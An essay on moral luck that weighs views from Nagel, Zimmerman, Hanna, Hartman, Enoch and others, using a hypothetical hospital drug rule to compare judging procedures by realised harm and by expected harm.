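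Suppose half the doctors in a region check for allergies before prescribing and half don't. Serious reactions occur in 1% of the careful doctors' patients and 3% of the careless doctors' patients. If all we know about a doctor is that her last patient had a serious reaction, the probability that she is careless rises from 50% to 75%. If her last patient had no reaction, it falls only to about 49%. So it is reasonable to think worse of the doctor whose patient had the reaction. But if we have watched two doctors and know that neither checks, a reaction in one doctor's patient is no further evidence of how careful she was.

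Rosebury (1995), in *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"*, applies this reasoning to Nagel's example of a parent who leaves a baby in the bath with the tap running. Nagel says the parent has done something awful if the baby drowns, but has merely been careless if it doesn't. Rosebury thinks the parent is equally guilty of negligence either way. If the baby drowns, the parent feels both horror at the death and self-reproach, and it is hard to separate the two. If the baby lives, the same self-reproach is appropriate, but the parent has no terrible memory to make it last.

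Rosebury also discusses Williams's example of a truck driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Williams thinks we would have doubts about a driver who stopped feeling bad too easily, and many philosophers take this to show that results matter morally even without fault. Rosebury replies that a conscientious driver knows his judgment is fallible, so he should wonder whether he was careless in some way he hasn't noticed, and whether he is letting himself off too lightly. When his friends reassure him, they are telling him that this time he can trust his own account. If he still feels awful once he is certain he wasn't negligent, Rosebury says his unhappiness is natural but isn't a moral feeling.

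The evidence argument is convincing about real life, where nobody has full information. It is weaker as a reply to Nagel, because his examples stipulate that the two people were equally careless, and many readers still want to blame one of them more. Rosebury has to say that those readers haven't fully taken in the stipulation, or are confusing their horror with a judgment. He may be right, but Michael Moore, who thinks results do affect blame, argues that if it is appropriate for the parent of the drowned baby to blame herself more, we have no good reason to deny that she is more to blame.

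The argument gives even less support for different verdicts on the hospitals' rules. Both hospitals give D to everyone, so the death cannot reveal a hidden difference in care. If doctors were unsure how dangerous D was, the death could still be evidence about the drug, but it would give the hospital whose patient survived the same reason to change its rule.

### Judging a choice when it is made

*Playing the Hand You're Dealt* (Enoch 2019) starts from rationality instead of morality. A basketball coach must decide which player takes the last shot of a tied game. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the argument, we can judge whether her decision was rational without knowing whether the shot went in, because its rationality depends on how well she chose given the probabilities available to her. If she gave the ball to her best shooter and he missed, she still made the right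 decision. So resultant luck doesn't affect at least one familiar kind of judgment about choices, and Enoch argues that moral judgment could work the same way.

He argues that one reason to want judgments of this kind is that we care about predicting what people will do. How well the coach chose is a better guide to her future decisions than whether one shot went in. A team looking for a coach should prefer someone who chooses well and loses a game by bad luck to someone who chooses badly and wins anyway.

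Critics can resist both steps. People often do predict from past results, whether or not they should, and Mitchell Berman has used the function of blame to argue for a different view of results. Williams rejects the comparison with rationality because he thinks Gauguin's success could justify his decision rationally as well as in other ways. For someone who agrees with Williams, the coach's case isn't a neutral example of judging a choice apart from its result. Most people will probably find the coach's case more persuasive than Gauguin's, but that is another judgment about cases.

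Enoch's comparison suits the question of which hospital's rule to copy. The two rules are identical, so the death at one hospital is no reason to prefer the other's. But his test differs from the expected-harm definition. The coach acts well if she responds sensibly to the probabilities available to her, whereas the hospital may have no way of finding out D's average harm. If every trial had wrongly shown D to be safe, the doctors would have chosen well by Enoch's standard, but the rule would still kill one patient in 2,000 on average.

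Matt Talbert's 2024 argument begins with cases where it is unclear who caused what. Sara Bernstein compares two pairs of assassins who each shoot a victim. In the first case, either shot alone would have killed him, while in the second, the victim is so hardy that it takes both. One theory holds that causes transfer energy or something similar to their effects, which suggests that each assassin contributes more when either shot would have been enough. On a theory based on what would have happened otherwise, each may contribute more when both shots are necessary. Bernstein and Carolina Sartorio think that how responsible people are can depend on how much they contributed.

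Talbert accepts that we may need a theory of causation to work out what each assassin is responsible for, but he finds it implausible that we need one to work out how blameworthy they are. Suppose a juror knows everything about the assassins' plans and motives, and then reads a book that changes her mind about causation. It would be odd if this gave her a reason to blame some of them more. Talbert concludes that the size of a person's causal contribution doesn't affect how blameworthy they are. And if an outcome could affect blame only through the person's causal connection to it, then the outcome doesn't affect blame either.

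This argument is useful because it avoids starting from the cases of the drivers and the gunmen, where intuitions are already divided. But it depends on the intuition that a change of theory shouldn't change how much anyone is to blame. Someone who thinks that causing harm increases blame may expect hard questions about causation to lead to hard questions about blame. Juries, after all, spend time on whether a defendant's act caused a death.

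Judging a rule by realised harm raises the same difficulty, whatever we decide about blame. The earlier disagreement about golf clubs and snipers was about what counts as causing harm. If an identical death could count as harm on one theory and not on another, our verdict on the rule will depend on which theory we use. A defender of the realised-harm standard could accept this more easily than someone who ties blame to causation, because it isn't obviously absurd for claims about a rule's effects to depend on what counts as an effect.

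### The case for counting results

Moore notes that we resent people who succeed in causing harm more than those who try and fail, that we feel guiltier when we cause harm ourselves, and that when we make a decision, we feel its consequences matter to the moral quality of the choice. He argues that the best explanation is that people who cause harm are more blameworthy. People who deny resultant moral luck can explain these reactions in the ways already described, such as that we mistake grief for judgment or suspect that the unlucky person was more careless. Moore needs to show that those explanations don't account for all of the difference in how we react.

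Moore also doubts that we really believe the Control Principle. We wouldn't ordinarily call a gunman lucky to hit his target from close range just because no hurricane blew the bullet away. Moore suggests that we want to protect moral judgment from freak events, but mistakenly describe this as protecting it from everything outside our control. That may explain why we are reluctant to blame people for freak accidents. But the patient's survival at the second hospital wasn't a freak event, since half of deficient patients survive, and the two hospitals differed only in something outside their control.

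Zipursky (2008) makes a legal version of the case for outcomes in *Two Dimensions of Responsibility in Crime, Tort, and Moral Luck*. He thinks one dimension of responsibility is how far an act expresses the person's faults, and the other is whether an event is something the person did. Two equally reckless drivers express the same fault, but if only one injures somebody, the injuring is one of that driver's acts, not just an event that followed. Zipursky concludes that the drivers can differ in blameworthiness even if they don't differ in fault.

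Zipursky's view differs from Zimmerman's point about scope in more than name, because Zipursky thinks that calling someone blameworthy means other people may properly respond to them in certain ways, and some responses are appropriate only towards a person who has injured somebody. The victim's family can reasonably demand something of the driver who hit him that nobody can demand of the other driver. Zimmerman could agree about the demand and still deny that it reflects a greater degree of blame. Whether we should side with Zipursky depends on whether blame is a single response or several different ones.

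Another argument is that people who accept luck elsewhere can't consistently reject it in results. Moore says that "luck is luck", so if it is morally irrelevant in one place it is irrelevant everywhere. Hartman supports the conclusion but rejects this argument, because it assumes what Moore's opponents deny. Many of them think luck can affect which choices people face, and so what they are blameworthy for, but not how blameworthy they are after making the same choice.

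Hartman tries to persuade his opponents with an example of three assassins. Sneezy would have fired, but a sneezing fit stops her from pulling the trigger. Off-Target fires, but a bird catches the bullet. Bullseye fires and kills her victim. All three have the same plan and carry it out with the same care as far as they can. Hartman's opponents accept that luck in circumstances can affect blame, so he thinks they should agree that Off-Target is more blameworthy than Sneezy, because only Off-Target made an attempt. But Bullseye differs from Off-Target in much the same way as Off-Target differs from Sneezy. Luck separates them, their mental states are almost identical, and the event that distinguishes them depends on a voluntary act. Hartman concludes that we have some evidence that Bullseye is more blameworthy than Off-Target.

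The obvious objection is that Sneezy didn't fire and the other two did. If blame depends only on what people freely do, a difference in blame between Sneezy and Off-Target gives us no reason to expect one between Off-Target and Bullseye. Hartman replies that his opponents need an argument for this principle and can't just appeal to the intuition behind it. But his own argument is an analogy, and his opponents have pointed to a difference between the cases that matters on their theory. He can fairly say that they haven't proved their theory, but that doesn't make his analogy strong.

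Some critics deny the starting point too. They think Sneezy and Off-Target are equally blameworthy, since both were fully committed to the murder and only a sneeze kept one of them from firing. Hartman says he wants to avoid arguments that rely on the usual intuitions about the reckless drivers, and he does, but he still needs people to share a judgment about Sneezy.

### What people say about the cases

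In *Crime and Punishment*, Fiery Cushman (2008) gave participants short stories that varied what a person wanted, what she believed would happen and whether she caused harm. Participants judged whether an act was wrong or permissible mainly by the person's state of mind, but when they judged blame and punishment, they also considered whether she had caused harm. So someone might think two hospitals' decisions were equally wrong and still want a harsher punishment for the one that caused harm.

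In many stories about luck, the unlucky person has also made a mistake. For example, a father leaves his child beside a bath, believing that the child will stay put, and the child climbs in and drowns. Liane Young, Shaun Nichols and Rebecca Saxe (2010) tested whether people were reacting to the death or to the father's false belief by including cases in which the belief was false but no harm followed. False beliefs affected moral judgments more than bad outcomes did, and participants thought false beliefs were less justified than true ones. This supports the view that outcomes affect blame partly because they change what we think of the person's reasoning.

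In studies from 2019 and 2023, Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery had some participants compare two people whose stories differed only in the outcome. These participants tended to judge both people equally blameworthy. Other participants read only one story, and those who read about the more harmful outcome blamed the person more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost all of that difference in blame was associated with a difference in how negligent the participants thought the person had been.

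Participants who read both stories can easily see that the two people took the same precautions. Those who read only the story in which the child drowns have to guess how careful the father was, and may take the death as a sign that he wasn't careful enough. Richards and Rosebury made a similar argument, but theirs was about what we reasonably infer about other people. Some of the participants may have been making a mistake, because if a story describes the father's precautions in full, the death adds little or nothing to what readers know about how careful he was.

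People who see both stories may give equal ratings to look consistent, even if they still feel that one father is worse. A statistical link between negligence and blame also doesn't show which judgment came first, because somebody who wants to blame the father may then describe him as negligent. Still, the ordinary tendency to blame unlucky people more disappeared for many participants when they compared the two cases directly, which makes it harder for Moore to treat that tendency as a settled conviction that results matter in themselves.

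Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń (2022), in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, reported ten experiments with about 2,000 participants. Those who learned that harm had occurred thought it had been more probable beforehand, and they judged the person more negligent and culpable. Similarly, someone investigating the hospital where the patient died is likely to overestimate how dangerous the rule looked when the committee adopted it, because they know about the death. Comparing the decision with the same decision at the other hospital could help correct this, but investigators usually begin with a death and have no surviving patient for comparison.

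These findings can't establish whether results make people more blameworthy, since most participants could be mistaken. But they weaken arguments on either side that rely on what everyone supposedly thinks.

### Whether the risk was already a harm

A defender of the realised-harm definition could avoid judging the rule differently at the two hospitals by arguing that D harmed the surviving patient too. She faced a 50% risk of death that she would not have faced on the standard drug. If imposing that risk was itself a harm, both hospitals harmed somebody and the rule is bad at both.

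Claire Finkelstein defends a view of this kind in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003). She argues that people have an interest in not being exposed to risk, so exposure makes them worse off even if nothing else happens. John Oberdiek, in *Imposing Risk* (2017), connects risk to autonomy. Someone who lays hidden traps across a field takes away safe routes from a walker, even if the walker crosses without stepping on one. Similarly, D took away the patient's safe course of treatment. On Oberdiek's view, imposing a risk can matter morally whether or not the person exposed to it notices.

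Stephen Perry and Thomas Rowe deny that risk is itself a harm. Rowe argues in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* that a risk doesn't interfere with a person's interests in the way a harm must. The surviving patient recovered as well as she would have on the standard drug, and she never knew she was in danger. If she had found out and been frightened, the fear would have been an ordinary harm that needs no special theory. On the comparative account, she therefore lost nothing unless safety is part of a person's welfare in its own right.

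The size of her risk is also unclear. As with "endanger", it depends on whether we go by the facts or by what the doctors knew. Someone who knew everything about the hospital that night, including where the nurse would be, might have said that she was never going to die. Anyone who treats risk as harm has to say which facts count. Oberdiek's comparison with traps works best if we leave out where the walker will step, because the trap closes off a route whether or not she would have taken it.

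Even if risk is a harm, the hospitals still differ, because both patients were exposed to the same risk but only one died. If a rule is bad whenever it has harmed anyone, both hospitals have a bad rule. But if we judge rules by how much harm they have done, the hospital with the death still has the worse one. Treating risk as a harm can also count the same loss twice. If a 50% risk of death counts as half a death, and the deaths themselves count in full, then giving D to two deficient patients causes one death on average but counts as two.

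The proposal helps with the survivor because the hospital exposed a particular person to danger. Its implications are less clear for hospitals that never see a deficient patient. Those hospitals have exposed nobody if risk depends on the facts about each patient's body. If it depends on what the doctors know, they have exposed every patient, and the rule is bad there too. But a hospital that has just adopted the rule and hasn't treated anyone has exposed nobody on either view, so we can't call its rule bad by pointing to a hidden harm.

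### Punishing attempts

US courts generally punish murder more severely than attempted murder, even though which crime a gunman has committed may depend on whether his victim tripped. H. L. A. Hart asked why someone who fails by accident should be punished less when he may be just as dangerous and wicked as someone who succeeds. If punishment should match blameworthiness, and results don't affect blameworthiness, then accidental failure shouldn't reduce the punishment.

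The Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962, is close to Hart's position. It grades most attempts the same as the completed crime. The main exception is for the gravest crimes, so attempted murder, the example that philosophers discuss most, ranks one grade below murder.

Rosebury thinks there can be good reasons to punish failed attempts less, even if the people who make them are as culpable as those who succeed. A lower penalty for failing gives a potential murderer some incentive to fail, and a few may bungle the attempt half on purpose. Punishing every bad decision whatever its result would also require the state to monitor people far more closely than most citizens would accept. These reasons concern how to run a legal system and would still apply if luck made no difference to what people deserve, so different penalties are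 weak evidence that it does.

Civil law depends on results even more. A negligent driver who hits nobody owes no damages, while one who hits a pedestrian may owe a great deal. Zipursky's explanation is that the injured person sues to get redress from someone who wronged her by injuring her, so if nobody was injured, there is nothing to redress. If the hospital was negligent, the family of the patient who died on D might have a claim, while the survivor might have none. A court deciding who may claim damages isn't ranking the hospitals' procedures, so this difference doesn't show that the second hospital had the better rule.

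David Lewis offered a different defence of the gap in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), where he imagined a system that openly punished people by lottery. Suppose each of two gunmen had a 50% chance of killing his victim, and the sentence is 30 years for murder and 10 for an attempt. The court could ignore what happened to the victims and make each gunman draw straws, with a 50% chance of either sentence. Each would then face the same risk of the longer sentence as he does under the present system, where the sentence depends on whether his victim dies. If the open lottery treats the gunmen equally, it is hard to see why the present system doesn't.

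The lottery can also fit the punishment to the danger. A gunman whose shot had a 90% chance of killing faces a 90% chance of the longer sentence, and one whose shot had a 10% chance faces a 10% chance. Lewis didn't claim to have shown that this is just. One of the gunmen will serve 20 years more than the other, even though they faced the same odds. They received the same punishment only if we count the risk of a long sentence as the punishment. That is much like counting the risk of death as the harm, and anyone who agrees with Rowe about the surviving patient should hesitate to accept it here.

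A regulator could treat hospitals similarly by fining them $1 million for each death on D. Over 500 patients, the average fine is $250,000, although only about 22 hospitals in 100 will pay anything. A hospital considering the rule therefore has a reason to reject it before anyone dies, and the regulator doesn't need to inspect every prescribing policy. Because the average fine is proportional to the average harm, a regulator who accepts the expected-harm definition could still sensibly wait for deaths before collecting money. But the regulator can't use the fines to tell which hospitals had the worse rule, since all 100 had the same one. And a hospital that has the rule but treats no one faces no fine, however dangerous the rule would be if a deficient patient arrived.

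## When the dangerous situation never arises

Two hospitals follow the rule of giving D and have each treated 500 patients. One patient at the first hospital had the enzyme deficiency and died. Nobody at the second had it, so all 500 patients recovered, as they would have on the standard drug. The hospitals differ only in who happened to fall ill nearby, which is circumstantial luck for the doctors.

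Under the realised-harm definition, the rule is bad only at the first hospital. This remains true if we average the harm over the patients each hospital has treated. At the first hospital, one patient in 500 had a 50% chance of dying on D, so the average harm compared with the standard drug was 0.5/500, or 0.001 deaths per patient. At the second hospital the average is zero because no deficient patients were treated there, so it leaves out the danger the rule poses to them.

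The average for the whole population is 0.0005, but a hospital with 500 patients can't get that figure from its own cases. Its average is zero with no deficient patients, 0.001 with one, 0.002 with two, and so on. About 61% of such hospitals would never see a deficient patient and would therefore find no danger, while the rest would find at least twice the population average.

Such an average therefore has the same defects as a record of realised harm. It would jump from zero to about 0.001 if the second hospital's next patient were deficient and took D, and until then nobody could use it to learn what D does to such a patient. A definition that counts this danger has to include situations the hospital hasn't met.

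### The collaborator and the two judges

Nagel raised the same problem about people who collaborated with the Nazis in the 1930s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a collaborator might have led an exemplary life if his employer had transferred him to Argentina in 1929. We condemn only the man who stayed, although neither he nor his counterpart in Argentina controlled whether he would live under the Nazis.

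In *Against Luck-Free Moral Responsibility*, Hartman discusses a simpler case from Judith Jarvis Thomson. Judge Actual and Judge Counterfactual would each freely take a bribe if offered one. Judge Actual gets an offer and accepts it, while Judge Counterfactual never gets one and retires with a clean record. This case resembles the hospitals more closely than Nagel's pair does, because we know from the start that both judges would do the same thing if offered a bribe.

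*What Makes Circumstantial Luck Different and Why it Matters* argues that in these cases, what depends on luck is different from what we judge people for. Luck brought the offer, but we blame Judge Actual for taking it. When a gunman's bullet kills someone, the death depends on luck and is also what we blame him for. If the distinction holds, someone may be able to consistently accept one kind of moral luck and reject the other.

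### Zimmerman's argument

Michael Zimmerman rejects both. His argument begins with two assassins, George and Georg, who have the same plan. George shoots and kills his target. Georg can't take his shot because a truck blocks his line of sight. The argument then runs as follows:

1. How blameworthy people are can't depend on anything outside their control.
2. Georg would have freely killed his target if the truck hadn't been there.
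3. The truck is the only relevant difference between Georg and George, and Georg didn't control it.
4. So Georg is exactly as blameworthy as George.
5. George is as blameworthy as we ordinarily take murderers to be, so Georg is too.

We can still blame Georg for planning a murder and going out to commit it. The man in Argentina never planned to collaborate. But if he would freely have done what the collaborator did, then by the same reasoning he is as blameworthy as the collaborator, even though there seems to be nothing to blame him for.

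Zimmerman accepts this. He separates the scope of responsibility from its degree, so he can say that the scope here is zero while the degree is the same as the collaborator's. The man is responsible "tout court", or simply responsible, because he would freely have collaborated. Zimmerman doesn't blame him for that fact, which the man never chose, but thinks it still affects his moral record.

The fifth step is easy to overlook, but Hanna (2012), in *Moral Luck Defended*, points out that the first four show only that the two assassins are equally blameworthy, which would also be true if neither were as blameworthy as a murderer. Nagel's own argument tends to reduce blame in this way. Hartman (2022), in *Free Will and Moral Luck*, gives the example of a woman who gets into her car drunk, intending to drive home, but takes a cab because the engine won't start. She seems to be responsible only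 for her intention. If luck makes no difference, a drunk driver whose engine started is responsible for no more than that, even if she killed a pedestrian. We can also imagine a woman who never formed the intention because a drunk driver had killed her father. If luck makes no difference there either, nobody is responsible even for the intention.

Zimmerman avoids this result by raising the lucky person's blame to match the unlucky person's. To do that, he needs the claim about what the man in Argentina would have done, because nothing else about the man is bad enough. As Hanna says, being easy to manipulate or too deferential to authority may reflect badly on someone, but not as badly as collaborating with the Nazis.

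Zimmerman extends this reasoning from trucks and job transfers to a person's own traits. Suppose Georg held back because he was too timid to shoot, or because he was deaf and didn't hear the insults that would have provoked him. Zimmerman thinks Georg is still as responsible as George if the trait was outside his control and he would have freely killed the man without it. The exception is a trait that Georg couldn't lack and still be Georg, since there is then no truth about what he would have done without it. Zimmerman says his view "opens up the floodgates", for praise as well as blame.

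### Why we hesitate to blame the lucky person

Enoch and Marmor, in *The Case Against Moral Luck*, reach the same verdict and try to explain why it seems wrong. Green and White have each decided, separately, to kill Orange. Green kills Orange first, and White arrives to find Orange dead. If White condemns Green, Green can reply that White is just as bad. White's intentions were plainly as bad as Green's, but what White did plainly was not, so it remains open whether they are equally blameworthy.

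The authors think White is as bad as Green, and that we hesitate to say so mainly because we can't be sure White would have gone through with it. White could admit that he is perhaps as bad as Green but add that nobody will ever know. Even if we were almost certain he would have fired, we wouldn't know the details of what he would have done. Uncertainty explains our hesitation better here than it does with reckless drivers. We may have strong independent evidence that a driver who hit nobody was more reckless than one who hit someone, but we can hardly be as sure that an emigrant would have collaborated as we are that a collaborator did.

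As further support, Enoch and Marmor observe that we condemn White more readily than the man in Argentina. If people were to blame only for what they did, it would be puzzling that coming so close counts against White. It makes sense if we are judging both men by what they would have done, because someone who comes close gives us better evidence of that. Enoch and Marmor acknowledge a competing explanation, that White had already formed a murderous intention and taken steps to carry it out. They think examples without such steps would still favour their account, but they don't work one through.

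They also distinguish being praiseworthy from being someone whom others have reason to praise. Debbie sees a child drowning on her morning walk and risks her life to save him. Edward is equally brave but never comes across anyone in danger. Even if we knew he would have done the same, we would have reasons to celebrate only Debbie, because her story sets an example. They think we might sympathise with Edward if he resented this, but might also find him childish.

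The hospitals are a better test of the explanation from doubt than Green and White are. The rule is written down and we have stipulated how deadly D is, so if we are still inclined to call the rule harmless at the second hospital, doubt about what the rule would do can't be the reason.

### Jimmy and Jenny

Hanna calls Zimmerman's strategy the counterfactual gambit. It holds that if someone would freely do a thing in certain circumstances, they are as responsible as if they had been in those circumstances and done it. Hanna's first counterexample is Jimmy, who has promised his spouse to stop eating at the local McDonald's. Jimmy knows he would give in if he drove past while it was open, so he regularly avoids driving past then. According to the gambit, he is as culpable as someone who has broken the promise. Hanna thinks he isn't culpable at all, or is culpable at most for the weakness itself,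 since he recognised a reason to stay away and acted on it.

A natural repair is to count only circumstances that the person can't control. Jimmy can avoid the restaurant, so what he would do there no longer counts against him. But if the restaurant closed, he would lose that control and become as culpable as a promise-breaker, which is absurd. The repair also leaves culpability dependent on luck. Suppose roadworks force a man exactly like Jimmy to drive past the restaurant, and he gives in. The two men differ only in the roadworks, so by Zimmerman's standard they should be equally culpable, but the repaired principle doesn't make Jimmy culpable.

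A better reply is that we should weigh everything Jimmy would do. He would avoid the restaurant whenever he could, and give in when he couldn't. Given both facts, we might find him about as culpable as someone who breaks a promise without planning to. Hanna considers this reply and finds it harder to believe when the act is a good one. If Jimmy knew he would do something admirable in a certain situation, and avoided that situation for despicable reasons, he would seem to deserve no credit, but on this reply he would still get some.

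He also thinks our reaction to Georg is a poor guide to the other cases. Georg was trying to kill someone and failed because of luck. Jimmy was trying to keep a promise, and the man in Argentina had no intentions about collaborating either way. This difference matters because Zimmerman's verdict is easiest to accept in Georg's case, and the argument then extends it to people whose plans were not interrupted by luck.

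Hanna's second counterexample is Jenny, who lives in a peaceful, stable and isolated utopia. She has never developed the traits that would help her resist tyranny, and she would collaborate under conditions like those of Nazi Germany. Hanna denies that she is as culpable as someone who actually collaborated, because those conditions are too remote from her life. He argues that culpability involves failing to respond to reasons. Jimmy may have some reason to work on his weakness, since he could easily end up outside the restaurant by accident. Jenny has no comparable reason to prepare for a dictatorship.

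The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Zimmerman would react to Jenny in the opposite way, because he considers all the counterfactuals about both people. We would then ask what the actual collaborator would have done in Jenny's utopia as well as what she would have done in his Germany. Perhaps he would have lived in her utopia as blamelessly as she does. If the two would act alike in every situation, they differ only in which situation each actually faced.

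This makes Zimmerman's verdict easier to understand, but Hanna can still say that the collaborator is to blame only for the item that came about. The reply is also incomplete without a way to combine the items on the list. Jimmy keeps his promise in most situations and breaks it in a few, and we can't tell from "weigh them all together" whether he is a little culpable or very culpable.

### Counting only nearby situations

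Rik Peels tries to keep luck out of blame without counting such remote possibilities. As Hartman explains Peels's view, an event is lucky only if it is outside the person's control and could easily have failed to occur, meaning that it doesn't occur in most of the possible worlds very similar to ours. What someone would do only in very different circumstances is therefore irrelevant to blame. Jenny's hypothetical collaboration would no longer count against her if her utopia is as secure as Hanna says. Judge Counterfactual remains blameworthy if he could easily have received an offer.

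Peels also drops Zimmerman's idea that a person can be blameworthy without being blameworthy for anything. He says that a person is blameworthy "for being such that" she would act wrongly, whereas Zimmerman says only that she is blameworthy because of this fact about her.

Hartman argues that some terrible acts still occur in worlds close enough to be a problem for Peels's account. In his example, Ben is neither very good nor very bad. His parents happened to miss a flight that crashed because of maintenance mistakes. If they had boarded, as they would have in most nearby worlds, Ben would have become consumed by anger and killed several airline employees. On Peels's account he is therefore to blame for something as bad as murder, even though nothing in his life resembles it. Someone might object that the murderous Ben is no longer a nearby possibility, since the two lives diverged years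 ago. Hartman answers that they were identical until Ben's parents missed the plane. How near the murderous Ben is seems to depend on whether we look from the day of the flight or from years later.

Measuring nearness raises a different problem in the hospital case. Suppose we treat the chance of an event as the proportion of nearby worlds in which it happens. A hospital with 500 patients has a 61% chance of never treating a deficient patient, so its clean record occurs in most nearby worlds and isn't lucky. With 1,000 patients the chance is about 37%, so the same record is lucky. The record becomes lucky at the 693rd patient, when the chance first falls below half. Peels needn't measure nearness this way, but it would be odd if the rule became worse at that point. The expected-harm definition has no such cut-off, because it can give an unlikely situation a small weight without excluding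 it.

### Hartman's case against luck-free responsibility

Zimmerman's larger claims are harder to defend than his verdict on Georg. Hartman imagines Sandra, a mild-mannered woman who in some remote circumstances would freely organise the deaths of hundreds of thousands of people. He also imagines Job, a janitor who in other remote circumstances would become a chemist and cure cancer. Zimmerman's view implies that Sandra is as blameworthy as someone who has committed genocide and that Job is as praiseworthy as someone who has found the cure.

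A person might also have been in infinitely many circumstances. Hartman concludes that on Zimmerman's view we are all infinitely blameworthy and infinitely praiseworthy, assuming that praise and blame don't cancel. Each total could still be finite if the amounts added for each circumstance shrank quickly enough, just as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never exceeds 1. But Zimmerman counts a murder that someone would have committed as fully as one they did commit, so he can't easily say that the amounts shrink.

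If the total is that large, nothing a person does in real life makes a noticeable difference to it. Someone who resists a bribe to avoid being blameworthy achieves almost nothing. Peels can answer that our choices shape our characters, which determine what we would do in other situations. According to Hartman, this answer only replaces one problem with another, because a single lie that altered someone's character could then make them blameworthy for a vast number of things they would have done as a result.

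Hartman's most elaborate argument concerns Charles, who enjoys gambling but has never been reckless. If Charles lost his job, he would freely gamble away the family's savings. He keeps his job, but his wife Jan somehow knows what he would have done and resents him for it. Hartman draws on Angela Smith's view that blame is a kind of moral protest against the attitude implied by what someone did. Charles thinks that gambling away the savings would be wrong, and he has neither done it nor formed any intention to, so Jan has nothing in his actual psychology to protest against. Yet she is well placed to blame him, since she is close to him, isn't a hypocrite and would have suffered from the loss. Hartman asks in what sense Charles is blameworthy if even she can't meaningfully blame him.

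Enoch and Marmor's distinction gives Zimmerman a partial answer. Jan's resentment could be pointless or unkind even if Charles is blameworthy, just as praising Edward could be pointless even if he is praiseworthy. Hartman makes the stronger claim that Jan's protest has no target at all. But that is a contradiction only for someone who accepts that being blameworthy means being open to protest. Anyone who thinks it means having a worse moral record can reject the conclusion, but must then say that Charles's record is worse because of a crisis he never went through.

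Zimmerman accepts such consequences because he thinks it unfair to blame the collaborator more than the man in Argentina when neither controlled what distinguishes them. Hanna and Hartman both find this unpersuasive. We can judge both of Thomson's judges by what they have done, and by that standard only Judge Actual is blameworthy. This would still be unfair if having the opportunity were irrelevant to blame, but that is what the two sides disagree about.

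### Swenson's equal opportunities

Philip Swenson tries to meet the demand for fairness without blaming people for things they never did. An article by William & Mary, his university, describes two people, Bob and Sally, who would both steal if they had the opportunity, but only Sally gets one. Bob looks good, though he hasn't made any choice. Swenson starts from the saying "to whom much is given, much is required" and argues that people who find it easy to do right deserve less credit for doing it.

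He works this out in terms of expected desert, the average amount of praise or blame a person will deserve, weighted by probability and with blame counted as negative. Suppose someone has a 90% chance of doing right, which would earn 10 units of praise, and a 10% chance of doing wrong, which would earn 90 units of blame. Her expected desert is:

(0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 90) = 9 − 9 = 0

A person who never gets the opportunity earns neither praise nor blame, so his expected desert is zero, the same as hers before she chooses. If the situation were so difficult that she had only a 10% chance of doing right, the figures could be 90 units of praise for doing right and 10 of blame for doing wrong. If p is the chance of doing right, the balance requires p times the praise to equal (1 − p) times the blame. This fixes the ratio of praise to blame but not the amounts, so 1 unit of praise and 9 of blame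 would also work in the first case, where she had a 90% chance of doing right.

If she does wrong, she deserves 90 units of blame, and the person without the opportunity still deserves none. Swenson can accept this difference because it comes from her choice. He therefore keeps the ordinary view that Judge Counterfactual isn't to blame for a bribe he never took. But if Judge Actual was certain to take the bribe, p is zero, so the blame must also be zero. The proposal seems to work only if there is some uncertainty about what people will freely do.

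Equal averages may not be enough for fairness either. Someone who dreads deserving blame would rather have no opportunity than a gamble between 10 units of praise and 90 of blame, even though both average zero. The calculation also assumes that praise and blame cancel. If Hartman is right that they don't, the two people have different prospects, because the one with the opportunity can expect 9 units of each and the other can expect neither.

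Swenson's scheme can't be used to compare procedures. Swenson can adjust how much praise or blame a choice earns so that the average comes to zero, but nobody can adjust how bad it is for a patient to die. If we could, a careful procedure and a reckless one would both average zero, so we couldn't tell them apart. The expected-harm definition instead uses the same kind of sum to find out which procedures have worse averages.

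### A bad rule that has harmed nobody

Zimmerman's idea of responsibility without an object is much easier to accept for a rule than for a person. An engineer can call a bridge too weak for lorries even if no lorry has ever crossed it. Likewise, the rule of giving D can be bad at a hospital with 500 recoveries, because of what would happen to a deficient patient. Some philosophers deny that there are truths about what a free person would have done, but that doubt is less of a problem for a written instruction.

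Several objections to Zimmerman also don't apply to the expected-harm definition. One is that Jan has nothing to protest against in Charles, but calling a rule bad isn't a protest addressed to the rule. Another, about infinite blame, depends on adding up everything a person would do. The definition takes an average instead, with weights that add up to 1, so if the worst harm is one death per patient, the average can't exceed that, however many situations we include.

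The example of Sandra remains a serious problem for the possible-harm definition, because almost any rule would do something terrible in some remote situation, just as almost any person might. Peels restricts the range to nearby situations, which excludes many of the strangest cases, but the example of Ben suggests that it won't exclude them all. Jimmy's case calls for a different precaution. If a hospital knew about the deficiency and sent every deficient patient elsewhere, "give D" would describe only part of what the hospital does, so we would have to judge both policies together.

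We judge the two hospitals' rules alike because they pose the same danger to any deficient patient who comes. Fairness is not a reason to do so, since nobody can be unfair to a rule.

Jenny's case is harder to translate. A hospital might be on a remote island where nobody has the deficiency and nobody ever visits. Its rule of giving D is harmless if only islanders count, but as dangerous as anywhere else if people on the mainland count too. Hanna's point about reasons suggests that the island's doctors have done nothing wrong by failing to prepare for a patient who will almost certainly never come. But they would be giving bad advice if they recommended the rule to a mainland hospital based on their own record.

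## Judging a procedure and blaming an agent

The island's doctors have done nothing wrong, but their rule would be a bad one to adopt on the mainland. We can criticize the rule without blaming the doctors because these are different kinds of judgment. Philosophers similarly distinguish two kinds of judgment about a single person.

### Character and accountability

Gary Watson drew the distinction in a 1996 essay, *Two Faces of Responsibility*. What he called attributability concerns what people's conduct shows about their values and aims. If a violinist drinks too much the night before an important concert, we may criticize her as self-indulgent without thinking that she owes anybody an apology. Accountability, the other face, involves holding someone to a demand that others are entitled to make, and we think resentment or a penalty may be appropriate if she doesn't meet it. Watson thought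 accountability raises a special question of fairness, because it seems unfair to impose such responses on people who had no reasonable chance to avoid them.

"This procedure is bad" is closer to the judgment of the violinist's character, since it describes the procedure and demands nothing of it. But attributability requires conduct that expresses what someone values, and the rule "give D" doesn't value anything. A better comparison is a brake that fails in cold weather because it was made from a bad batch of rubber. Any engineer would still call the brake defective, even though it had no control over the rubber used to make it.

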